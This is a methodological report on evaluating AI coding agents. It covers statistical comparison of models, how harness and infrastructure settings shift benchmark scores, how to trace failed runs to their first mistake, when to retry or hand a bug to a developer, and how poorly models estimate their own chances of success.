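If the institute doubled its test to 120 bugs and the pattern stayed the same, with A winning 20 disagreements and B winning 8, p would fall to about 0.04. But A's lead could also shrink in the larger test. With this much disagreement, the institute would need roughly 190 bugs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead, and about four times as many for a 5-point lead. Most teams will never have that many suitable bugs, so a private test will probably reveal large differences and leave small ones undecided. Price and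 speed are reasonable grounds for choosing between models that the test can't separate.

Testing many models makes false positives more likely, because a comparison between two equal models will still produce a p below 0.05 up to one time in twenty. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of the top thirty models and found 194 significant differences before correcting for this and 41 afterward. A team that tries ten models and finds one significant winner should test that winner again on new bugs.

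### Counting bugs, not runs

When models attempt each bug several times, the simplest approach is to give each model a score for each bug equal to the fraction of its runs that succeed, such as 0.6 for three successes in five. One model's lead over another is the average difference between their scores across all the bugs.

A method called the bootstrap estimates how uncertain the lead is. A computer draws 60 bugs at random from the 60 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It calculates the lead on this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give the confidence interval. For models A and B, the interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, which includes zero and so agrees with the McNemar test.

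The computer must draw bugs rather than individual runs, because all the runs on one bug share its difficulty. Suppose the institute ran both models five times and every run gave the same result as the first. It would have learned that the models are consistent, but nothing new about which is better on bugs it hasn't tried. If it counted the runs separately, A would have 50 wins to B's 20 and p would drop below 0.001, which would look like overwhelming evidence even though it came from the same 14 bugs.

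In the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* results, the margin of error on Opus 5.5's score is 1.9 points either way if it covers only random variation between runs on the same tasks, and 4.7 points if it also covers variation in the choice of tasks. For Fable 5.1, the two margins are 0.4 and 3.7 points. Someone choosing a model for future bugs needs the larger margin, because those bugs won't be the ones in the test.

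Opus 5.5 led Astra by 3.6 points in that test, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7. Opus 5.5 scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, of which 8 favored Opus 5.5 and 6 favored Astra. A team that can afford both models may therefore gain more from trying the second when the first fails than from knowing which is slightly better on average.

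The lead also depends on how Vrdoljak and colleagues handled unfinished runs. They discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output length, which removed 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. Assuming the replacement runs earned Opus 5.5's average score, counting the 27 original runs as zero instead would have eliminated the lead.

Some gaps between models are larger than even a deliberately wide margin of error. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark meant to test whether agents can work like senior engineers, has 60 tasks with three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and Fable 5.1 passed 32.2%, a gap of 20 points against a margin of 17.3. Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is well within that margin.

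A team with a fixed budget must choose between more bugs and more runs. For n bugs with m runs each, the uncertainty in a model's average follows this formula:

(standard error)² = (variance between bugs + variance between runs ÷ m) ÷ n

More runs reduce only the second part, while more bugs reduce both. With 300 runs per model, the institute will get a more precise average from 100 bugs with three runs each than from 60 bugs with five. It still needs repeated runs to measure consistency, and three is a small sample for any one bug. An agent that fixes a bug 80% of the time will succeed three times in a row about half the time, so three successes don't prove that it will always fix that bug. Results from three runs are more informative when averaged over many bugs, as in pass^3.

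### How the harness and the hardware change the score

The harness can matter as much as the model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so luck can't explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues found a similar spread on the public leaderboard, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine harnesses and scores between 33.6% and 63.4%. Different teams made these entries at different times, so the harness may not be the only cause of the spread. One team entered the same model three times with nominally the same harness, and its agent solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The team had presumably improved the harness between entries.

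In other cases, the harness mostly affects how many tokens a model uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

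Liu and colleagues found that the better of two harnesses sometimes depends on the model. Agentless, the harness used for DeepSeek's figure on SWE-bench Verified, did better than a rival with one model and worse with another. Because a harness doesn't raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, a score from one harness can't be converted into a score for another.

The computers that run the tests can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

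Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six levels of computing resources, from strictly the recommended amount to no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the lowest level to the highest. Crashes caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, but this drop explains only part of the rise. Up to about three times the recommended resources, crashes fell but the score didn't clearly change, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the crashes fell. The agent could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

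A memory limit can therefore favor one model over another. One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of Python libraries, and when memory is low, the run ends before they have written any of their solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and succeed under the same limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points in a test of 227 tasks, each run ten times. Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it didn't measure this. It advises readers to be skeptical of gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Even a larger gap can be misleading if one tester allowed much more memory than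 the other.

### What to hold fixed

When a team compares models, the model should be the only thing that changes. In practice, that means controlling the following:

- Use one version of one harness for all the models, unless the team is comparing complete products.
- Choose an effort setting for each model and record it. Fable 5 gained almost 9 points on Cursor's tasks between its lowest and highest settings. Companies also use different names for their settings, so "high" for one model may not match "high" for another.
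- Set limits on time, steps and spending that agents rarely reach. Jiang and colleagues raised their spending limit from $3 to $5 per run after the lower one cut off some complex tasks, and none of their 900 runs then hit a limit. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours per task for the same reason.
- Give every run the same memory and processing power, with some room for brief peaks. In Anthropic's experiment, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount prevented almost two-thirds of the crashes without clearly changing the score.
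- Record the exact version of the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results hold only for the configuration tested, and that a change to the model, the prompt or the tools calls for a new test of whatever it affects.
- Alternate between the models and spread the runs over several days, so that a slow afternoon doesn't count against only one of them.

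The test will also change as the team finds mistakes in it. Terminal-Bench has a rule for deciding which old results are still usable. If a change affects what the agent sees or can do, such as a reworded task or more memory, the agents have to run again. If it affects only the grading, the testers can regrade the existing work. Corrections to the documentation require neither. The institute can follow the same rule if it saves the patch and the trajectory from every run.

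## Finding out why a run failed

A failed grade doesn't show whether the agent misread the bug report, searched in the wrong place, chose a bad fix, or wrote a good patch that the tests wrongly rejected. The right response depends on the cause. A more detailed bug report may help an agent that lacked information, but if the tests are wrong, paying for a stronger model would probably waste money.

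### Tracing a failure to its first mistake

Jiang and colleagues worked out a procedure for this when they diagnosed the 243 failures among their 900 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. They grouped the tasks by project, so that they could learn each project's conventions, and began with the tasks that had failed least often. Three researchers examined the failures independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. For each failed run, they took these steps:

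1. They compared the agent's patch with the reference patch, noting which files each one changed and whether the two behaved the same way.
2. If the comparison didn't explain the failure, they restored the project's code from just before the human fix and read the code around the change.
3. They read the trajectory from the beginning to find the earliest step that departed from a workable repair.
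4. If the agent's own reproduction script had passed but the hidden tests had failed, they read the hidden tests. They blamed the tests only when several reviewers agreed that the patch did what the report asked and what the human developers intended.
5. They gave the failure a single label, for its earliest decisive mistake.

Suppose an agent repairs the language institute's code for saving loans but not its code for renewing them. Comparing the patches reveals the omission, but only the trajectory can show why it happened. If the agent never opened the renewal file, it failed at localization, and naming the file in the next run may be enough. If it read the file and judged it harmless, it misunderstood how the bug works, and naming the file probably won't be enough.

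A team working on a live bug has no reference patch, but if another model has already fixed the bug, the team can use that model's patch instead. Otherwise, the team has to start from the failing test and work back through the trajectory.

### Three failed runs

The Python setting that Gemini 3 Pro split into two items came from the task django-14771. The agent had to make Django's development server keep any `-X` options when it restarts. These options turn on special features of Python. Gemini wrote `-X` and `utf8`, while the human developers wrote `-Xutf8`. The patches were short, so the researchers could see the difference without restoring the code. They saw in the trajectory that Gemini's own script had passed, so they turned to the hidden test, which required the exact list of items that the human fix produces.

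Both forms work, so this failure isn't evidence that Gemini is bad at debugging. Another model might have copied the joined form from a similar option in the line above, but that would only show that it followed the project's style more closely.

GPT-5's lost edit happened in scikit-learn-13135, a task about sorting numbers into bins. The program finds the centers of several clusters and places the bin edges halfway between neighboring centers. If the centers are 9, 1 and 5, the edges are 5 and 3, which are out of order, and the program fails. GPT-5 correctly decided to sort the centers first, which would give edges at 3 and 7. After that edit silently failed, it sorted the edges instead. In this example, that would give edges at 3 and 5, which are in order, but the second should be 7.

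The trajectory shows that GPT-5 diagnosed the bug correctly and then lost the fix, so a retry might have been enough. Someone who read only the final patch would conclude that it had misdiagnosed the bug.

In django-16560, the task about database constraints, the models missed the `ExclusionConstraint` class in the PostgreSQL folder. Their patches worked with Django's default database but not with PostgreSQL's exclusion constraints. Searching the whole project for subclasses of `BaseConstraint` would have found the missing class, so a rerun could ask the agent to list all of those subclasses before editing anything.

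### Where the 243 failures began

| Stage | Failed runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 44 runs misread the task or lacked specialist knowledge, and 27 followed a misleading hint |
| Localization | 17 | The agent missed some of the code that needed to change |
| Strategy and logic | 90 | The repair was incomplete, badly chosen or hard-coded for one situation |
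| Editing and execution | 4 | A command failed without the agent noticing |
| Validation | 61 | The tests rejected a plausible fix in 40 runs, and in 21 the patch broke something else or ran at the wrong moment |

The validation group contains 21 runs where the agent was at fault and 40 where it was not. In one of the 21, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped Astropy from changing the precision of certain decimal numbers, but its rule was so broad that it also converted true-or-false values into decimals. Counting the other 40 runs as successes would have raised the three models' combined solve rate from 73.0% to 77.4%.

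The models failed for somewhat different reasons. Claude had trouble understanding the problem in 32.9% of its 70 failures and with strategy in 31.4%. Strategy accounted for 41.5% of Gemini's 82 failures and 37.4% of GPT-5's 91. GPT-5 produced the most partial fixes of any model (21), and Gemini had the most runs in which it chose the wrong approach altogether (13). About a quarter of each model's failures were in validation.

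Each model also failed exactly nine times because of a misleading hint and three times because of hard-coding. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared weakness. But every model ran every task three times, so the nine failures could come from three tasks, and the three failures from one. Gemini's failures were concentrated in this way, since 72 of its 82 came from 24 tasks that it never solved. The percentages are therefore less precise than a total of 243 failures would suggest, and small differences between the models' profiles may depend on a few tasks.

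### Why localization looks easy here and hard in distributed systems

Only 7% of these failures began at localization, while the best models in DistDebug-Bench missed more than a quarter of the faulty code. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues attributed a failure to localization only if the fix required code that the agent had neither opened nor changed. When Claude updated Astropy's code for writing tables but not its code for reading them, they classed the failure as an incomplete repair. DistDebug-Bench might well have counted the same omission as a missed block.

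Agents can also come across the faulty code without identifying it as the cause. In the distributed-systems study by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra mentioned 83.3% of the faulty functions in its written explanations but identified only 59.8% in its formal answers.

The choice of categories makes a large difference even on ordinary coding tasks. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, traced 102 failed runs to their first decisive error and placed 41.2% of these errors in the localization phase. They had no separate category for misunderstanding the problem, and they excluded tasks with ambiguous descriptions or tests for unstated requirements. Combining the first two groups in the table above and leaving out the 40 plausible fixes gives 88 of 203 failures, or 43%. The tasks and agents differed, so the close match may be a coincidence, but the two studies probably disagree less than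 their headline figures suggest.

The bug reports differ too. Many in DistDebug-Bench contain neither a stack trace nor the name of any faulty code. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of the credibility of bug-fixing benchmarks, found that, of 61 solved tasks, 49 needed changes to only one file and 35 had reports describing a specific case that triggered the bug. Of 25 failed tasks whose fixes the models had not seen before, none had a report containing a hint about the solution, and 15 needed changes to several files.

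Familiarity may also help on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI got models to reproduce parts of the human-written fixes. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kubernetes and Elasticsearch are also famous public projects.

An agent working on a small Python bug can usually run a script to check its theory, but failures in distributed systems are often hard to reproduce. In both the successful and the failed runs on one ZooKeeper bug, the agent opened the log that contained the crucial error. In the successful runs, it searched the log for the word "Exception". In the failed runs, it looked at particular lines or searched for messages about leader elections, and found errors unrelated to the cause.

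### Tasks that defeated every agent

*Beyond Resolution Rates*, by Mehtiyev and Assunção, uses 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The agents combine 14 models with 8 harnesses, and the newest Claude model among them is Opus 4.5. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and 416 by only some. The agents used 12.4% of all their computation on the 55 unsolved tasks.

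Twelve of the unsolved tasks look easy. The human fix for each changes at most ten lines in one file, and human reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' attempts at them. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the twelve cases, but usually made the change in the wrong part of the program's design.

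One of the twelve involves Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution Mac screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution so that it displays properly. Because of a bug, it saved the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line human fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code that were working as intended.

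Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to this kind of misjudgment. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or didn't know how a typesetting system worked. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing patches with the human fix, and some of the hidden tests may have been unfair. OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the hard tasks it audited in the same benchmark. Before concluding that a bug is beyond current models, a team should check the tests as Jiang and colleagues did.

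### Long runs and failed runs

A long run may be a sign of trouble. For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5, which wrote about 15,800 tokens in a typical failed run and 8,200 in a successful one.

Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a long run from the effect of a hard bug. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore compared different agents on the same task, and the pattern reversed. Successful agents took an average of 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. Of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took longer on 263. The better agents may have investigated more thoroughly.

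A rule that stops every run after 40 steps would therefore cut off many good attempts at hard bugs. How the agent uses its steps is more informative. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of the run on testing (0.50). However, one agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending almost no steps on tests. These results compare whole agents, so they are more useful for choosing an agent than for deciding whether to stop a particular run.

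### Whether the model or the harness matters more

In the same data, changing the model usually made more difference than changing the harness. Solve rates in the SWE-agent harness differed by up to 51.5 percentage points between models. The gap between harnesses was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The agents' results on individual tasks seem to support the same conclusion, although differences in the models' overall scores partly explain them. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses had the same result on 71% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for two agents with the same harness but different models. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 66.6%, so they could have had the same result on at most 48.5%. The low figure mainly reflects how much stronger one model was, which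 a buyer would already know from the scores.

The agreement figures are more useful for deciding whether to try again in another harness. Two agents with Opus 4.5 agreed on 93% of tasks, and each solved slightly under 80%. By a rough calculation, the second agent solved about one in seven of the tasks that the first failed. Each agent ran only once per task, so some of those successes might also have come from running the first agent again.

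The harness can still greatly affect a particular model's score. Devstral 2's score differed by almost 29 points between the two harnesses Bjarnason and colleagues tried. If the trajectory shows lost edits, truncated output or misused tools, changing the harness is a sensible next step. If the tools worked but the agent reasoned its way to the wrong repair, changing the model would probably help more.

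### Finding the first mistake automatically

Reading trajectories by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues built a program called TrajAudit to do it. They define the earliest decisive error as the first step where a different action could have turned the failure into a success, with everything before it unchanged. Their test set contains 102 failed runs averaging 52 steps, and human annotators marked the decisive step in each.

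TrajAudit starts with the failing test and its error message, and asks a language model which phase of the work probably went wrong. It then hides most of the output in the trajectory, keeping only code changes and messages containing words such as "error" or "exception". An investigating agent reads this shortened record and can reopen any hidden part before it names the step where the mistake happened and explains it.

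With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier method. It came within three steps in 65.7% of cases, and its explanation matched the annotators' in 52.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more of the exact steps (55.9%) but gave fewer correct explanations (45.9%). TrajAudit used about 138,000 tokens per failure.

The program got these results without a reference patch. With one, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 49.0%, perhaps because it focused more on code changes and less on earlier mistakes in planning. It did need the failing test, though, and Wang and colleagues kept only runs in which exactly one test had failed. More complicated failures would probably be harder to diagnose.

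TrajAudit is weakest at finding early mistakes. When the decisive error came in the first fifth of the run, it found the exact step only 19% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. When it chose the wrong step, that step came after the actual error in 81% of cases. A bad plan often isn't visible until the agent starts editing, so a developer using such a tool should also read the steps before the one it names.

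The annotators checked their own work more convincingly by testing corrections. For 30 of the failures, they wrote a correction for the marked step without looking at the reference patch, and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded. This suggests that a developer who finds the mistake can often correct it and let the agent finish the job. It doesn't prove that the marked step was the only cause, because a human correction also gives the agent new information and might have worked at a later step too.

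### Rerunning with one thing changed

A diagnosis based on reading a trajectory is a guess. The team can test it by running the agent again with one change, such as more evidence, the name of the faulty file, another harness or another model. If two things change at once, the team won't know which one made the run succeed. Because results vary between identical runs, the team should also repeat the original setup a few times for comparison.

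Jiang and colleagues did this for some tasks that had failed in every run. In django-13023, the report mentioned only a `TypeError`, but the hidden tests also required the code to handle a `ValueError`. The researchers added a warning that reports may be incomplete and that hidden tests often cover more than they describe. All three models then handled both errors and passed. In another task, Gemini went from failing every run to passing every run after the researchers added a warning to keep numbers as numbers. The people who wrote these warnings had read the tests, so the warnings show why the runs failed but aren't a practical way to improve a score.

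Extra instructions did not help where the models lacked specialist knowledge, such as the detailed rules for web requests. Jiang and colleagues recommend giving agents the official documentation in such cases.

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, gave agents one piece of correct information at a time and told them to trust it. It ran GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks from three SWE-bench collections. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 31 especially difficult bugs in distributed systems, with and without a short set of logs, test output and notes about the code. The table gives average solve rates, and its first four rows cover only bug fixes.

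| Added information | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the human fix changed the code | 23.2% | 37.1% | Li and colleagues |
| The functions that the fix needs to call | 23.2% | 37.7% | Li and colleagues |
| The chain of function calls around the bug | 23.2% | 39.8% | Li and colleagues |
| The tests that the fix must pass | 23.2% | 67.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Logs, test output and notes | 31.0% | 50.0% | Yan and colleagues |

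Agents failed on most of the bugs even when they knew where to make the change. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that choosing the repair causes more failures than finding the code. Seeing the tests helped agents far more than knowing the location, but the same tests graded the patch, so part of the gain could come from revealing unstated requirements. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests with a plain description of what the program should do, the benefit shrank by only about 4 points. A precise statement of the correct behavior therefore seems to be one of the most useful things a team can add to a bug report.

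Agents can supply some of this information themselves. In a further trial, a stronger model wrote a reproduction test for a weaker one, whose solve rate rose by 19 to 28 points. When the weaker model also wrote the test, splitting the work this way raised its solve rate by at most 4 points.

In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the added material turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Each model ran each bug only once in each condition, so some of these changes were luck, but luck alone would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. All ten models improved. With the added material, GLM 4.7, an open-weight model, solved 48.4% of the bugs at $0.60 each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it solved 41.9% at $2.31 each. A team may therefore want to collect better evidence before paying for a better model. The notes never stated the fix, but at least one described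 the behavior of a suspect function so specifically that it provided part of the diagnosis.

Accurate evidence can also mislead an agent. For one bug in the Kvrocks database, the added material correctly reported that a test had failed because disk use had grown past 512 MB. One of Kvrocks's logs also has a default limit of 512 MB. Claude Opus 4.6 linked the two figures and used 45 of its 205 steps to read the storage code. The fault was in the code that copies data to other servers, where a process had become stuck writing to a network connection. Evidence collected close to the fault is more likely to help than a measurement of its distant effects.

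These experiments and ECLoop, which made agents investigate before editing, give good reason to think that missing requirements, missing evidence and hasty edits cause some failures. Other explanations have less support. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models follow bad hints because training has made them too eager to comply with users, but they didn't rerun those tasks with the hints removed. Mehtiyev and Assunção's account of the twelve easy-looking tasks also rests on reading the patches.

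### Retry, switch or take over

If an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug on each of three independent tries, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one success is about 66%. To benefit from this, the team has to recognize the successful patch. If it picks one of the three at random, its chance of getting a correct patch is still 30%.

A weak test helps only a little. Suppose a test accepts every correct patch but also half of the wrong ones, and the team keeps the first patch that passes. After up to three tries, the team will have a correct patch 44% of the time, a wrong one 52% of the time and nothing 4% of the time. Li and colleagues found that tests written by agents fully reproduced the reported problem in only 20.5% of cases and missed some of the required behavior in another 55.5%. A team shouldn't rely on an agent-written test to choose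 between patches unless a person has checked it.

The tries may also fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance on half of a team's bugs and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but three tries now solve only 47% of the bugs, and each failure makes the next try less promising:

| | First try | Second try, after one failure | Third try, after two failures | Solved within three tries |
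|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bug has a 30% chance | 30% | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| Half have a 60% chance and half have none | 30% | 17% | 8% | 47% |

Real agents are often closer to the second row, so one retry is usually reasonable, but a fourth or fifth needs a better justification, which the trajectories can provide. If an edit silently failed, or if each run searched in a different place, chance played a large part and another try may work. If every run reached the same wrong explanation, the next one probably will too.

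The team should then change whatever the diagnosis suggests. An agent that never found the relevant code needs a better bug report or the name of a relevant file. If the agent had the right information but chose a poor repair, a different model is worth trying, preferably one with different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, had different strengths in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. The new model should start without the old one's explanation, which might lead it into the same mistake.

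A developer should take over when strong models keep failing in the same way despite good evidence, when only the team knows the missing fact, or when nobody has a test for whether a fix is correct. Failed runs often identify the right file or produce a script that reproduces the bug, so the developer can start from there. At the institute, a developer who sees that two runs have overlooked renewals could add "Renewed loans show the wrong date too" to the report. If the next run also leaves the renewal code alone, fixing those lines by hand will probably be quicker.

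## Asking a model how likely it is to succeed

A team that gets more patches than it can read carefully will want to know which ones to distrust. One quick approach is to ask a model how likely each patch is to work. Asking how likely a fix is before the model attempts it might also help the team decide which bugs to keep for a human developer. Both uses depend on how well the estimates match the actual results.

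### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts ten bugs and fixes four. The table shows three sets of estimates it might have given, scored by three common measures.

| Estimates | For the four fixed bugs | For the six unfixed bugs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% each | 40% each | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 95% each | 85% each | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
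| Mixed | 90, 90, 80, 70% | 90, 80, 80, 70, 70, 60% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. The flat estimates are perfectly calibrated, since the agent gave every bug 40% and fixed 40% of them, but they don't help anyone decide which patches to read. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. The inflated estimates discriminate perfectly, because every fixed bug got a higher estimate than every unfixed one, but someone who took "85%" literally would accept six bad patches.

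Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. To calculate it, one groups similar estimates, finds the gap between each group's average estimate and its success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. In the mixed row, the agent estimated a 90% chance of fixing each of three bugs and fixed two of them, a gap of 23 points. The other gaps are larger, and the weighted average is 38 points, which is an ECE of 0.38.

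AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. In the mixed row, the success has the higher estimate in 14 pairs and ties in 6, so the AUROC is (14 + 3)/24, or 0.71.

The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues used to measure predictability, depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. Estimating the true average success rate p for every bug gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. The mixed estimates contain more information but score worse than that because they are so inflated.

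A team can correct poor calibration afterward by replacing each stated figure with the model's past success rate when it gave similar figures, so "85%" in the inflated row would become 0%. This recalibration can't help with the flat row, where the figures don't distinguish one bug from another. Outside coding, *Knowing What You Know* (2026) reports that recalibrating a model's confidence scores repaired their calibration but raised AUROC only from 0.662 to 0.672.

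### What three models predicted about their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent using the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code and its history, but it couldn't run tests or change anything.

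The researchers asked agents for estimates before, during and after the work. The "before" agent saw only the task and the original code. The "during" agent saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trajectory, and the "after" agent saw the finished patch. In a variant of the "after" condition, they told the agent that its job was to find problems.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
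|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models gave estimates far above their actual success rates. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The best scores Kaddour and colleagues got from the models were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

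The estimates were also little better than guesses at separating good patches from bad ones, although 100 tasks are too few to measure this precisely. For estimates made after the work, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Opus 4.5. Each model's estimates were slightly better at this when made before the work, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

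Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began and warned that the exact name of an outside setting would be hard to know. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during a run fell as it went on, whether or not it succeeded. Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate. It fell by 46 points on tasks the model solved and by 38 on tasks it failed, so a team that stopped runs when the estimate fell sharply would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

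Asking another model for a second opinion didn't help much either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, so favoritism toward a model's own patches doesn't explain the overconfidence.

### What looking for bugs achieved

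In a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, the agent had to make search results include one more identifier. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched the code around it and estimated an 85% chance that the patch would work. The bug-seeking reviewer traced the data further and found that the function that builds the response would still leave the identifier out. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

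Bug-seeking review lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on solved ones. That improved calibration, because the estimates had been much too high, but it gave no new information about which patches to trust. For Opus 4.5 and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones (16 points against 8 for Opus 4.5, and 18 against 5 for Gemini). This suggests that their reviewers found some real faults, though chance could explain both differences. The bug-seeking review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

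For GPT-5.2-Codex, simple recalibration worked better than looking for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve between stated and actual success rates. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs. The 0.01 is probably too low if the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, which the paper doesn't rule out.

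Correcting the estimates with even a perfect curve would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates would be fairly close to 35%. A team could then predict roughly how many patches would fail, but it would still have to read them all to find out which ones had failed.

### How much broken tasks could explain

OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so some of the patches that failed may have been correct. A rough bound on the effect (this report's, not Kaddour and colleagues') assumes that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that the tests rejected a correct patch for each of them.

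| | Average estimate after the work | Measured success | Highest possible success | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 4 points |

All three models would still be overconfident, but Claude's gap would be close to zero. The real gaps are probably much larger than these minimums, because a model that failed most of the tasks is unlikely to have solved every broken one. Some broken tasks also have weak tests that let bad patches pass.

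Grading errors also make the models look worse at telling their successes from their failures. If the successes wrongly graded as failures had estimates like those of the recorded successes, the true AUROC for estimates made after the work could be as high as 0.65 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.58 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Even at 0.65, a randomly chosen failure would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen success about a third of the time.

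### Predicting success before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how likely they were to solve 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

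The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

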